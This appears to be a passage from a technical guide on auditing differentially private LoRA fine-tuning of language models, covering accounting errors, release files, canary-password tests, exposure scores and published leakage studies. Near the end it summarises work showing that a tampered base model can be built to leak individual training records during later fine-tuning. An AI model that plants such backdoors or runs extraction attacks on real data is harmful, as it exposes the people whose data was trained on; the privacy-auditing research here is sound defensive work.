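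Packing several messages into one sequence changes the record from a message to a sequence, so the sampling rate must be calculated from the number of sequences. If 100,000 messages fill 10,000 sequences, a batch of 1,000 sequences has a sampling rate of 1/10. A program that divides 1,000 by the number of messages reports 1/100. The signal-to-noise ratio from the previous section would then be reported as 0.45 when it is actually 4.5.

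A guarantee for each sequence may not protect a message, even if the message fits inside one sequence. If the program packs messages end to end, removing one shifts the text after it and can change thousands of later sequences. Giving each message a fixed place, with filler text if it is absent, limits the change to one sequence. Removing a message then replaces that sequence with another, and the privacy accounting must cover replacement. By group privacy, an epsilon of 3.3 and a delta of one in a million for adding or removing a sequence become at most 6.6 and 28 in a million for replacing one.

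### Weights that the private optimiser misses

LoRA software often lets engineers train a few other layers in full, such as the embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent each token). If a non-private optimiser trains those layers, the reported epsilon does not cover the released model, however much noise the adapter receives. For example, non-private training may change a token's embedding only when the token occurs in the data. A reseller could then compare the embeddings with the base model's to see which unusual words appeared in the archive.

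Before training, the engineer should compare the list of trainable weights with the list that the private optimiser handles. After training, subtracting the base model's weights from the adapted model's shows whether any other weights have changed.

The opposite fault can also occur, where the reported epsilon rises but the adapter does not train. Imran Ahamed's *The DP-LoRA silent corruption* describes first-hand such a problem with Opacus, a widely used library for private training. A researcher had used about 45 GPU-hours on six LoRA runs. The logs showed epsilon rising as expected, but all six models were unusable. When larger epsilons did not help, the researcher compared an adapter weight with its starting value and found that it had not changed.

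Ahamed and an Opacus maintainer traced the problem to the program's setup, which connected Opacus to the model before moving the model to the graphics card. Moving the model first fixed the problem.

The optimiser was probably not updating the weights at all. Ahamed suggests that it had added noise to a gradient of zero, so the guarantee still held, but that noise would have moved the weights. A single test step can catch this fault, because noise should change both A and B in the first step, even though A's gradient is zero.

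His recommended setup also turns Poisson sampling off, because GPT-2's code fails on an empty batch. But Lebeda and colleagues point out that the Opacus accountant they used assumes Poisson sampling. The shop can leave Poisson sampling on, since a batch averaging 1,000 messages will practically never be empty.

### Repeated runs and tuning

Suppose the shop trains ten adapters on the archive with the example settings, varying only the learning rate, and releases the best one. Rényi divergences add up across runs, so the total at each order is ten times that of a single run. The limit for "plover-7731-Kite" rises from 23 to 3,300 in a million, and the limit for the random password rises from 1.4 to 2,000 in ten billion. These limits hold even if the shop releases all ten adapters or uses the result of each run to choose the next learning rate.

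A tighter limit applies if the shop fixes all ten learning rates in advance and reveals nothing about the nine other adapters. The attack can succeed on the released adapter only if it would succeed on at least one of the ten. Its chance of success is therefore at most the sum of the ten separate limits, which is 230 in a million for "plover-7731-Kite" and 1.4 in a billion for the random password. This sum works well for rare events such as password recovery, but it is useless for membership inference, where guessing succeeds half the time.

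The same addition applies if the shop retrains on the archive every month and releases each version. A program that resumes after a crash may also reset the accountant to zero and report an epsilon for the remaining steps only, so the accountant's step count should match the total in the training log.

### Other files in the release

The shop can release adapters saved partway through training, because the accounting already allows for an attacker who watches every step. That protection doesn't extend to files that the program computes from the messages without noise:

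- Training logs may contain sample messages, exact losses or gradient lengths.
- A tokeniser (the component that splits text into tokens) may list a frequently repeated password as a single token if the shop built its vocabulary from the archive.
- A configuration file may contain the random seed. An attacker who can reproduce the noise can subtract it, so the seed must be secret and hard to guess.
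- A record of which messages were in each batch removes the protection from sampling. In the example run, epsilon would again be about 31 for a message that was used 20 times.

Even the number of messages in each batch can reveal information about the training data. *Counting on Dummies* (2026) shows how to include published counts in the privacy accounting for random allocation. For each file in the release, the shop should check whether the program produced it from the noisy weights alone or also used the messages. Tests with planted passwords can expose some of these faults, but they can't show that none remain.

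### What to report

A report for the example run could contain the following:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Record | One message |
| Neighbouring relation | Adding or removing one message |
| Epsilon and delta | 3.3 at one in a million |
| Rényi divergences | 0.34 at order 2, 0.94 at order 5, 1.43 at order 7, 1.79 at order 8 |
| Training settings | Noise multiplier 1, sampling rate 1/100, 2,000 steps |
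| Sampling method | Poisson, with at most 1,300 messages per batch |
| Accountant | Rényi, with the name and version of the software |
| Runs on the archive | One, after tuning on public conversations |

The neighbouring relation matters because hiding whether a message was replaced usually takes about twice as much noise as hiding whether it was removed. A reader can use the divergences to calculate the limit on recovering a strong password without the floor set by delta.

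Gomez and colleagues propose reporting Gaussian DP, which would replace the epsilon and delta entry with a single μ. The shop should still publish the other entries, because a reader who knows only μ can multiply it by the number of copies to get a limit for a repeated password, but can't check the sampling method or calculate the tighter limit that uses the training settings.

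## Testing the adapted model with planted passwords

A team that has checked its code can also attack its own adapter. The usual method goes back to *The Secret Sharer*. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) added one invented sentence, "My social security number is 078-05-1120", to a small collection of financial news and trained a language model on it. When they typed the opening words and the first three digits, the model completed the number, even though it had only about 600,000 weights and they had stopped training before it began to overfit. Researchers call a planted string like this a canary.

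In a second test, Carlini and colleagues planted "The random number is 281265017". After the opening words, the model's most likely next digit was 0, so always choosing the most likely digit would not have produced the planted number. But when they scored all one billion nine-digit numbers, the planted one ranked as the most likely. The second most likely number differed from it by one digit and was about 15 times less likely. A test that only prompts the model can therefore miss a secret that ranking all the candidates would reveal.

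They turned the rank into the exposure score:

exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank)

With a billion candidates, exposure can be at most about 30 bits. They estimated exposure by fitting a curve to a sample of scores instead of scoring every candidate, so some estimates exceeded 30. Their search algorithm always recovered the number when the estimate was above 33 and never when it was below 31.

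Differential privacy reduced the estimated exposure from 31 to between 1.1 and 3.2, even at an epsilon of one billion, which gives no meaningful privacy guarantee. Each model contained only one canary, so these small values are hard to distinguish from chance. A number that was never in the training data has an exposure of 2.8 or more about one time in seven.

### The procedure

For the help desk, the test could run as follows.

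1. **Write the messages.** Compose 2,000 realistic support messages, each from a different invented customer and each containing "My credential is" and a password. The customer's name gives the attacker a separate prompt for each password.
2. **Generate the passwords.** Let software draw random 40-bit passwords like the one in the earlier examples. A language model is a poor source, as Irregular's repeated string showed.
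3. **Split them at random.** Plant 1,000 messages in the archive and hold back the other 1,000. The held-back half shows how often an attack succeeds without any leak, a control that the RockYou experiment lacked.
4. **Train the adapter.** Use exactly the settings intended for release, because models with the same epsilon can memorise different amounts. Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, recommend planting the canaries in the run that produces the released model, so that the test covers that model and not a copy.
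5. **Compare the two halves.** For each password, measure how much its probability rose from the base model to the adapted model, how it ranks among random candidates, and whether the model produces it when prompted with the text before it.

In the last step, the shop should score the password's tokens separately from the rest of the message. A model may have learned the invented customer's name and complaint without learning the password, and a score for the whole message would combine what it learned about each.

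The shop can also plant some passwords in two or five messages each to test how quickly the risk grows with the number of copies. This puts no customer at risk, because the planted passwords don't unlock any account. But planting too many canaries can make the model perform worse. Mitchell and colleagues planted 3,000 canaries ten times each, replacing 6.4% of their training data, and found that many copies of very random canaries made the model worse at predicting ordinary emails.

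### An exposure calculation

Scoring all 1.1 trillion possible passwords would take too long, so the shop draws 1,048,575 of them at random and scores each one in the planted password's place. Together with the planted password, that makes 2²⁰ strings. Suppose the planted password comes 64th. Its exposure is

20 − log₂ 64 = 20 − 6 = 14 bits

Scaled up to all 2⁴⁰ candidates, the rank is about 2²⁶, or 67 million. An attacker with one guess would still almost certainly fail. But one who has stolen a slow hash and can test 10,000 candidates a second would need less than two hours, compared with three and a half years for the full search. This assumes the attacker can list the candidates in order of their scores. Carlini and colleagues' algorithm for doing so is efficient when the model has memorised the secret strongly, but less so at low exposure.

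If the planted password ranks first, the shop knows only that its exposure is probably around 20 bits or more, while recovery in a single guess requires the full 40. An exposure of 20 bits can be enough for a shorter secret. *Memorization in NLP Fine-tuning Methods* (2022) planted a six-digit number 50 times and treated an exposure of about 20 as the point at which extraction becomes reliable.

A held-back password has an exposure of at least E with a probability of about 2^(−E), so half of them score 1 or more and the average is 1.44. For a planted password, differential privacy limits that probability to

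e^ε · 2^(−E) + δ

At the example run's epsilon of 3.3, at most about 1.7 in 1,000 planted passwords should reach 14 bits on average. If 20 in 1,000 did, the shop should look for a fault in the code.

### A lower limit on epsilon

The same reasoning turns any attack into a lower limit on epsilon. Suppose the shop flags every password whose probability rose by more than a threshold chosen in advance. It flags 300 of the 1,000 planted passwords and 3 of the 1,000 held back. The ratio is 100, but three false alarms are too few to give a reliable rate. With 95% confidence, the true detection rate is at least 27.2% and the true false-alarm rate at most 0.87%. Therefore

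ε ≥ log((0.272 − δ) / 0.0087) ≈ 3.4

This is slightly above the reported 3.3, so the code probably provides less protection than the privacy accountant calculated. The same two rates give a μ of at least 1.8.

The number of canaries limits how high a lower bound on epsilon the test can establish. Even if the attack flagged all 1,000 planted passwords and none of the others, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 0.37%, so the lower bound would be only 5.6.

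| Passwords in each half | Highest epsilon the test can show | Highest μ the test can show |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| 1,000 | 5.6 | 5.4 |
| 3,000 | 6.7 | 6.1 |
| 11,000 | 8.0 | 6.8 |

If a shop claims ε = 8 and tests it this way with 1,000 passwords in each half, the test cannot disprove the claim, even if the attacker identifies every planted password. *Efficient and Private* (Ma, Passerat-Palmbach and Usynin, 2024) used 30 mislabelled training examples and 30 mislabelled test examples as canaries for small text classifiers. With so few canaries, even a perfect attack could not have shown an ε above 2.

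Random passwords avoid the ceiling because their false-alarm rate is known in advance, so the shop does not have to estimate it from the held-back half. A password that was not in the training data is as random as the 1,048,575 candidates drawn for comparison, so its chance of ranking first is one in 1,048,576. If 10 of the 1,000 planted passwords ranked first, epsilon would have to be at least 8.5. Actually recovering a password is even stronger evidence, because a lucky guess is far less likely than ranking first by chance.

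These calculations treat the passwords as independent trials, but all of the passwords influence the same adapter. A formal audit therefore needs a statistical method designed for a single training run. The simpler calculations are still good enough to find large faults.

### Which canaries a LoRA adapter memorises

Carlini and colleagues found that a canary's exact format made little difference, but Mitchell and colleagues found that the type of canary matters a great deal for LoRA adapters. They fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 models on the Enron emails, mainly using the 12-billion-parameter version at rank 64. They wrote 6,000 texts for each type of canary, planted 3,000 of them between 1 and 30 times each, and held back the rest.

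Some canaries consisted of 60 random tokens, and others of a template filled with invented names, addresses and phone numbers. A third type, which Panda and colleagues proposed in 2025, repeated a pair of tokens that each occur only once in the training data and never side by side. The new canaries were emails that a Gemma model wrote at a high temperature, which makes unlikely words more probable. At a temperature of 0.8 the emails read normally, and at 3 they look like random text.

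Mitchell and colleagues used two attacks. The first compared each canary's probability under the fine-tuned and base models, as the help-desk attacker can. They converted the separation between the two halves into an estimate of μ, adding 0.5 to the counts used to calculate each rate so that perfect separation gave an estimate of 7.17 instead of infinity. The second attack gave the model 50 tokens of a canary and checked how closely its continuation matched the next ten.

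Emails generated at a high temperature worked best for membership inference, and those generated at moderate temperatures, from 0.8 to 1.5, worked best for reconstruction. Random tokens did worse than the high-temperature emails unless the researchers planted them 30 times, which suggests that a text can be too random for an adapter to memorise easily.

The temperature that produces the most easily memorised canaries depends on the adapter's rank. With the 1-billion-parameter model and ten copies of each canary, a rank-4 adapter most readily memorised emails generated at temperatures of 0.8 and 1.0. The most readily memorised emails were those generated at 1.5 for rank 16 and at 2 for rank 64. The fully fine-tuned model memorised even random tokens so well that the estimate of μ reached its upper limit.

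This could mislead a shop that tests a low-rank adapter with random passwords alone, because the adapter may fail to learn them but still learn a more natural secret, such as a passphrase or "plover-7731-Kite". The shop should keep the random passwords, since their p₀ is known, and add a second group that follows a human pattern. If software draws the bird, the digits and the toy from fixed lists, p₀ is known for that group too. The comparison with Mitchell and colleagues' random canaries is only approximate, because those canaries contained 60 random tokens and a password has perhaps eight, so the adapter has less to learn.

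### Canaries under very weak noise

Mitchell and colleagues also trained the smaller model with DP-SGD at rank 64, planting each canary once. The noise multiplier was 1/256, compared with 1 in the example run. After 2,700 steps, the model predicted new emails as well as one trained without differential privacy. The privacy guarantee was almost meaningless, with a μ of about 13,000, or 572 if each canary took part in only five steps. By the estimate in the section on training, the signal-to-noise ratio is about 25, high enough that an attacker who knew the right direction in the weights would detect almost every canary.

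The measured leakage was far lower. The estimated μ was below 1.35 for every older type of canary, including Panda and colleagues', and only the new canaries exceeded that level. At a μ of 1.35, an attack detects 75% of planted canaries with 25% false alarms. In a comparison of models after about 1,350 steps, the same tiny amount of noise pushed the estimate below that level for all canaries except some generated at temperatures between 0.8 and 1.5.

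A little noise protects well against known attacks, as in Carlini and colleagues' experiment. But a company that tested with only the older canaries would have found no sign of leakage in a model with almost no privacy guarantee.

A company that keeps the adapter private and releases only text generated with it can run a similar test. Mitchell and colleagues generated 100,000 emails with each fine-tuned model, trained a second model on those emails, and tested the second model for the original canaries. They still found strong signs that the canaries had been in the original training data and could do some reconstruction, although attacking the original model worked considerably better.

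### LoRA at epsilon 8 and 0.1

*Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models* (Marek, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest comparison of measured leakage under differential privacy. The researchers mainly used Pythia 1B, which was pretrained on the Pile. They adapted it in four ways: full fine-tuning, training only the last layer, LoRA at rank 8, and prefix tuning, which trains extra vectors that the model processes before the text. They trained each version without differential privacy, at ε = 8, and at ε = 0.1, treating each 256-token sequence as one record.

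The experiments used six datasets. Four came from the Pile and so resembled the original training text: two sets of book passages, one of code and one of Enron emails. The other two were a set of English chat dialogues with summaries and a set of German Wikipedia articles.

One membership inference attack used a shadow model, which the attacker trains like the target, but on other text from the same source. Another attack used the public base model for comparison, and this attack is closer to what the reseller can do. The table shows the average results for LoRA.

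| Test | No privacy | ε = 8 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC with a shadow model, text like the Pile | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| AUC with a shadow model, other text | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| AUC with the base model, text like the Pile | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| AUC with the base model, other text | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Exposure of random canaries, text like the Pile | 3.03 | 1.54 | 1.54 |
| Exposure of random canaries, other text | 2.59 | 1.60 | 1.58 |

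At ε = 8, an attacker with only the base model did barely better than guessing, while a shadow model gave a clear advantage. The gap can be larger on other models. On Pythia 1.4B with text like the Pile, the shadow-model attack on LoRA had an AUC of 0.98 at ε = 8, and the base-model attack had 0.58. A reseller has no other tickets from the shop to train a shadow model on, but a former employee might.

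Marek and colleagues conclude that text resembling the original training data is at greater risk. Averaged over all four methods, the shadow attack at ε = 8 had an AUC of 0.78 on such text and 0.73 on the rest. Whether the exact passages had been in the Pile made little difference, since the AUC for LoRA was 0.69 on book passages from the original training set and 0.70 on passages held out from it. The evidence that resemblance increases risk is modest, because only two datasets represent unfamiliar text and the order reverses for LoRA at ε = 0.1. However, it is consistent with Mitchell and colleagues' finding that low-rank adapters learn natural text more readily than random strings. Ordinary support messages may therefore be easier to detect than the random passwords inside them.

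For a small δ, an epsilon of 0.1 limits the average AUC to about 0.525, but the shadow-model attack on LoRA reached 0.66 on German Wikipedia. Either the program did not provide the privacy guarantee, or the member and non-member texts differed in some way besides membership. Attacks that used the base model instead stayed within the limit, so the shadow model may be the cause. For example, if its training text included the non-members, it would score them differently from the members.

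### The extraction results

To measure exposure, Marek and colleagues put ten random tokens in front of 1% of the training records and compared each prefix with 256 alternatives, so the highest possible score was 8.

They call prefix tuning the method most vulnerable to extraction in their results, but the least vulnerable in their discussion. Their measurements mostly support the first claim, and only for training without differential privacy. For random canaries in text like the Pile, exposure was 7.41 with prefix tuning, 5.98 with full fine-tuning and 3.03 with LoRA. Full fine-tuning was the most exposed, however, when the canaries were made of invisible characters. At ε = 8, all four methods were close to chance for random canaries, with average exposure between 1.54 and 1.76.

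For LoRA, the scores at ε = 8 and ε = 0.1 are almost identical on each dataset in the Pile group but vary across datasets, from 0.67 on the Enron emails to about 2 on one set of book passages. This suggests that the scores mainly reflect the probability the base model already assigned to the prefixes. With full fine-tuning, the average exposure for random canaries in this group was 1.56 at ε = 8 but 3.74 at ε = 0.1, even though the stronger guarantee should keep the average below about 1.6.

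The design of the canaries may explain both odd results. All the prefixes planted in a dataset came from the same ten tokens, so the base model could favour all of them at once. The fine-tuned model could also learn the tokens from many records together, which a guarantee for one record doesn't limit. The shop can avoid the problem by drawing every password independently and subtracting the base model's score.

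### Is epsilon 8 enough?

Marek and colleagues warn that sensitive data remain vulnerable to both membership inference and extraction at ε = 8, and recommend ε below 0.1. By contrast, *Evaluating Memorization in Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning*, a workshop paper, reports that weak differential privacy is enough to stop extraction attacks without much loss of usefulness. It bases this on running an existing extraction attack on three language models and two datasets.

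Du, Liu and Cao (2025), in *Can Differentially Private Fine-tuning LLMs Protect Against Privacy Attacks?*, also found that training with a fairly high epsilon greatly reduced the measured risk. They planted about 90 copies of "The secret code is hzdh0831" in a Wikipedia dataset, which made up 0.25% of the training samples. They ranked the code among 1,000 strings generated by the model, so exposure could not exceed about 10 bits. Models trained without differential privacy memorised the code strongly under both full fine-tuning and LoRA. Adding differential privacy sharply reduced exposure, even though group privacy gives no useful guarantee for so many copies.

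The choice of attack explains part of the disagreement. Marek and colleagues' exposure test used only the fine-tuned model's own predictions. When they tried membership inference under the same restriction, LoRA's AUC at ε = 8 was only 0.51. The higher figures come from attacks that used a shadow model, which the extraction tests did not use. A better extraction attack could therefore find more than these experiments did.

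The choice of metric accounts for much of the rest. If the scores of members and non-members follow normal distributions, an AUC of 0.71 corresponds to a μ of about 0.78. An extraction attack of that strength would raise the average exposure from 1.44 to about 2.75 bits, far below the 40 bits needed to identify the random password. Its chance of recovering a password in one guess would be about 2 in 10 billion for the random password, 34 in a million for "plover-7731-Kite", and 3.6% for the common password.

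Marek and colleagues' membership results may be correct, but neither those results nor their exposure scores at ε = 8 support their warning about extraction. The warning matters most to people who could be harmed if someone learned that their message was in the archive, and to customers with weak passwords. In all of these tests, ε = 8 left no measurable risk of extracting a strong password that appeared in a single message.

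### Why a test can't prove safety

If an attack identifies more planted passwords than the reported epsilon allows, the privacy claim is wrong, however the attack works. A failed attack doesn't prove the claim, because a better attack may succeed. For example, Mitchell and colleagues found that, with weak noise, the same training passed with one set of canaries and failed with another.

A failed attack also puts only a weak limit on that attack's success rate. If the shop recovers none of its 1,000 planted passwords, it can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 0.3%. The proven limit for the random password in the example run is 1.4 in ten billion. Confirming that limit by testing would take more than 20 billion planted passwords.

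The base model may also be unsafe. Feng and Tramèr showed in 2024 that someone who alters a model's weights before publishing it can make the model capture individual records during later fine-tuning. That person knows where in the weights to look, but the shop does not, so an ordinary test with planted passwords could miss the leak. They also showed that leakage from such a model under DP-SGD can come close to the proven limit. A weak guarantee that looks safe in tests on an unaltered base model may therefore offer little protection when the base model has been tampered with.

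The proof still holds in this case if the training code is sound, because it makes no assumption about the starting weights. The shop should still download the base model from its original publisher and compare the file's checksum with the published one. This rules out a tampered copy, but not a publisher who altered the model before releasing it.
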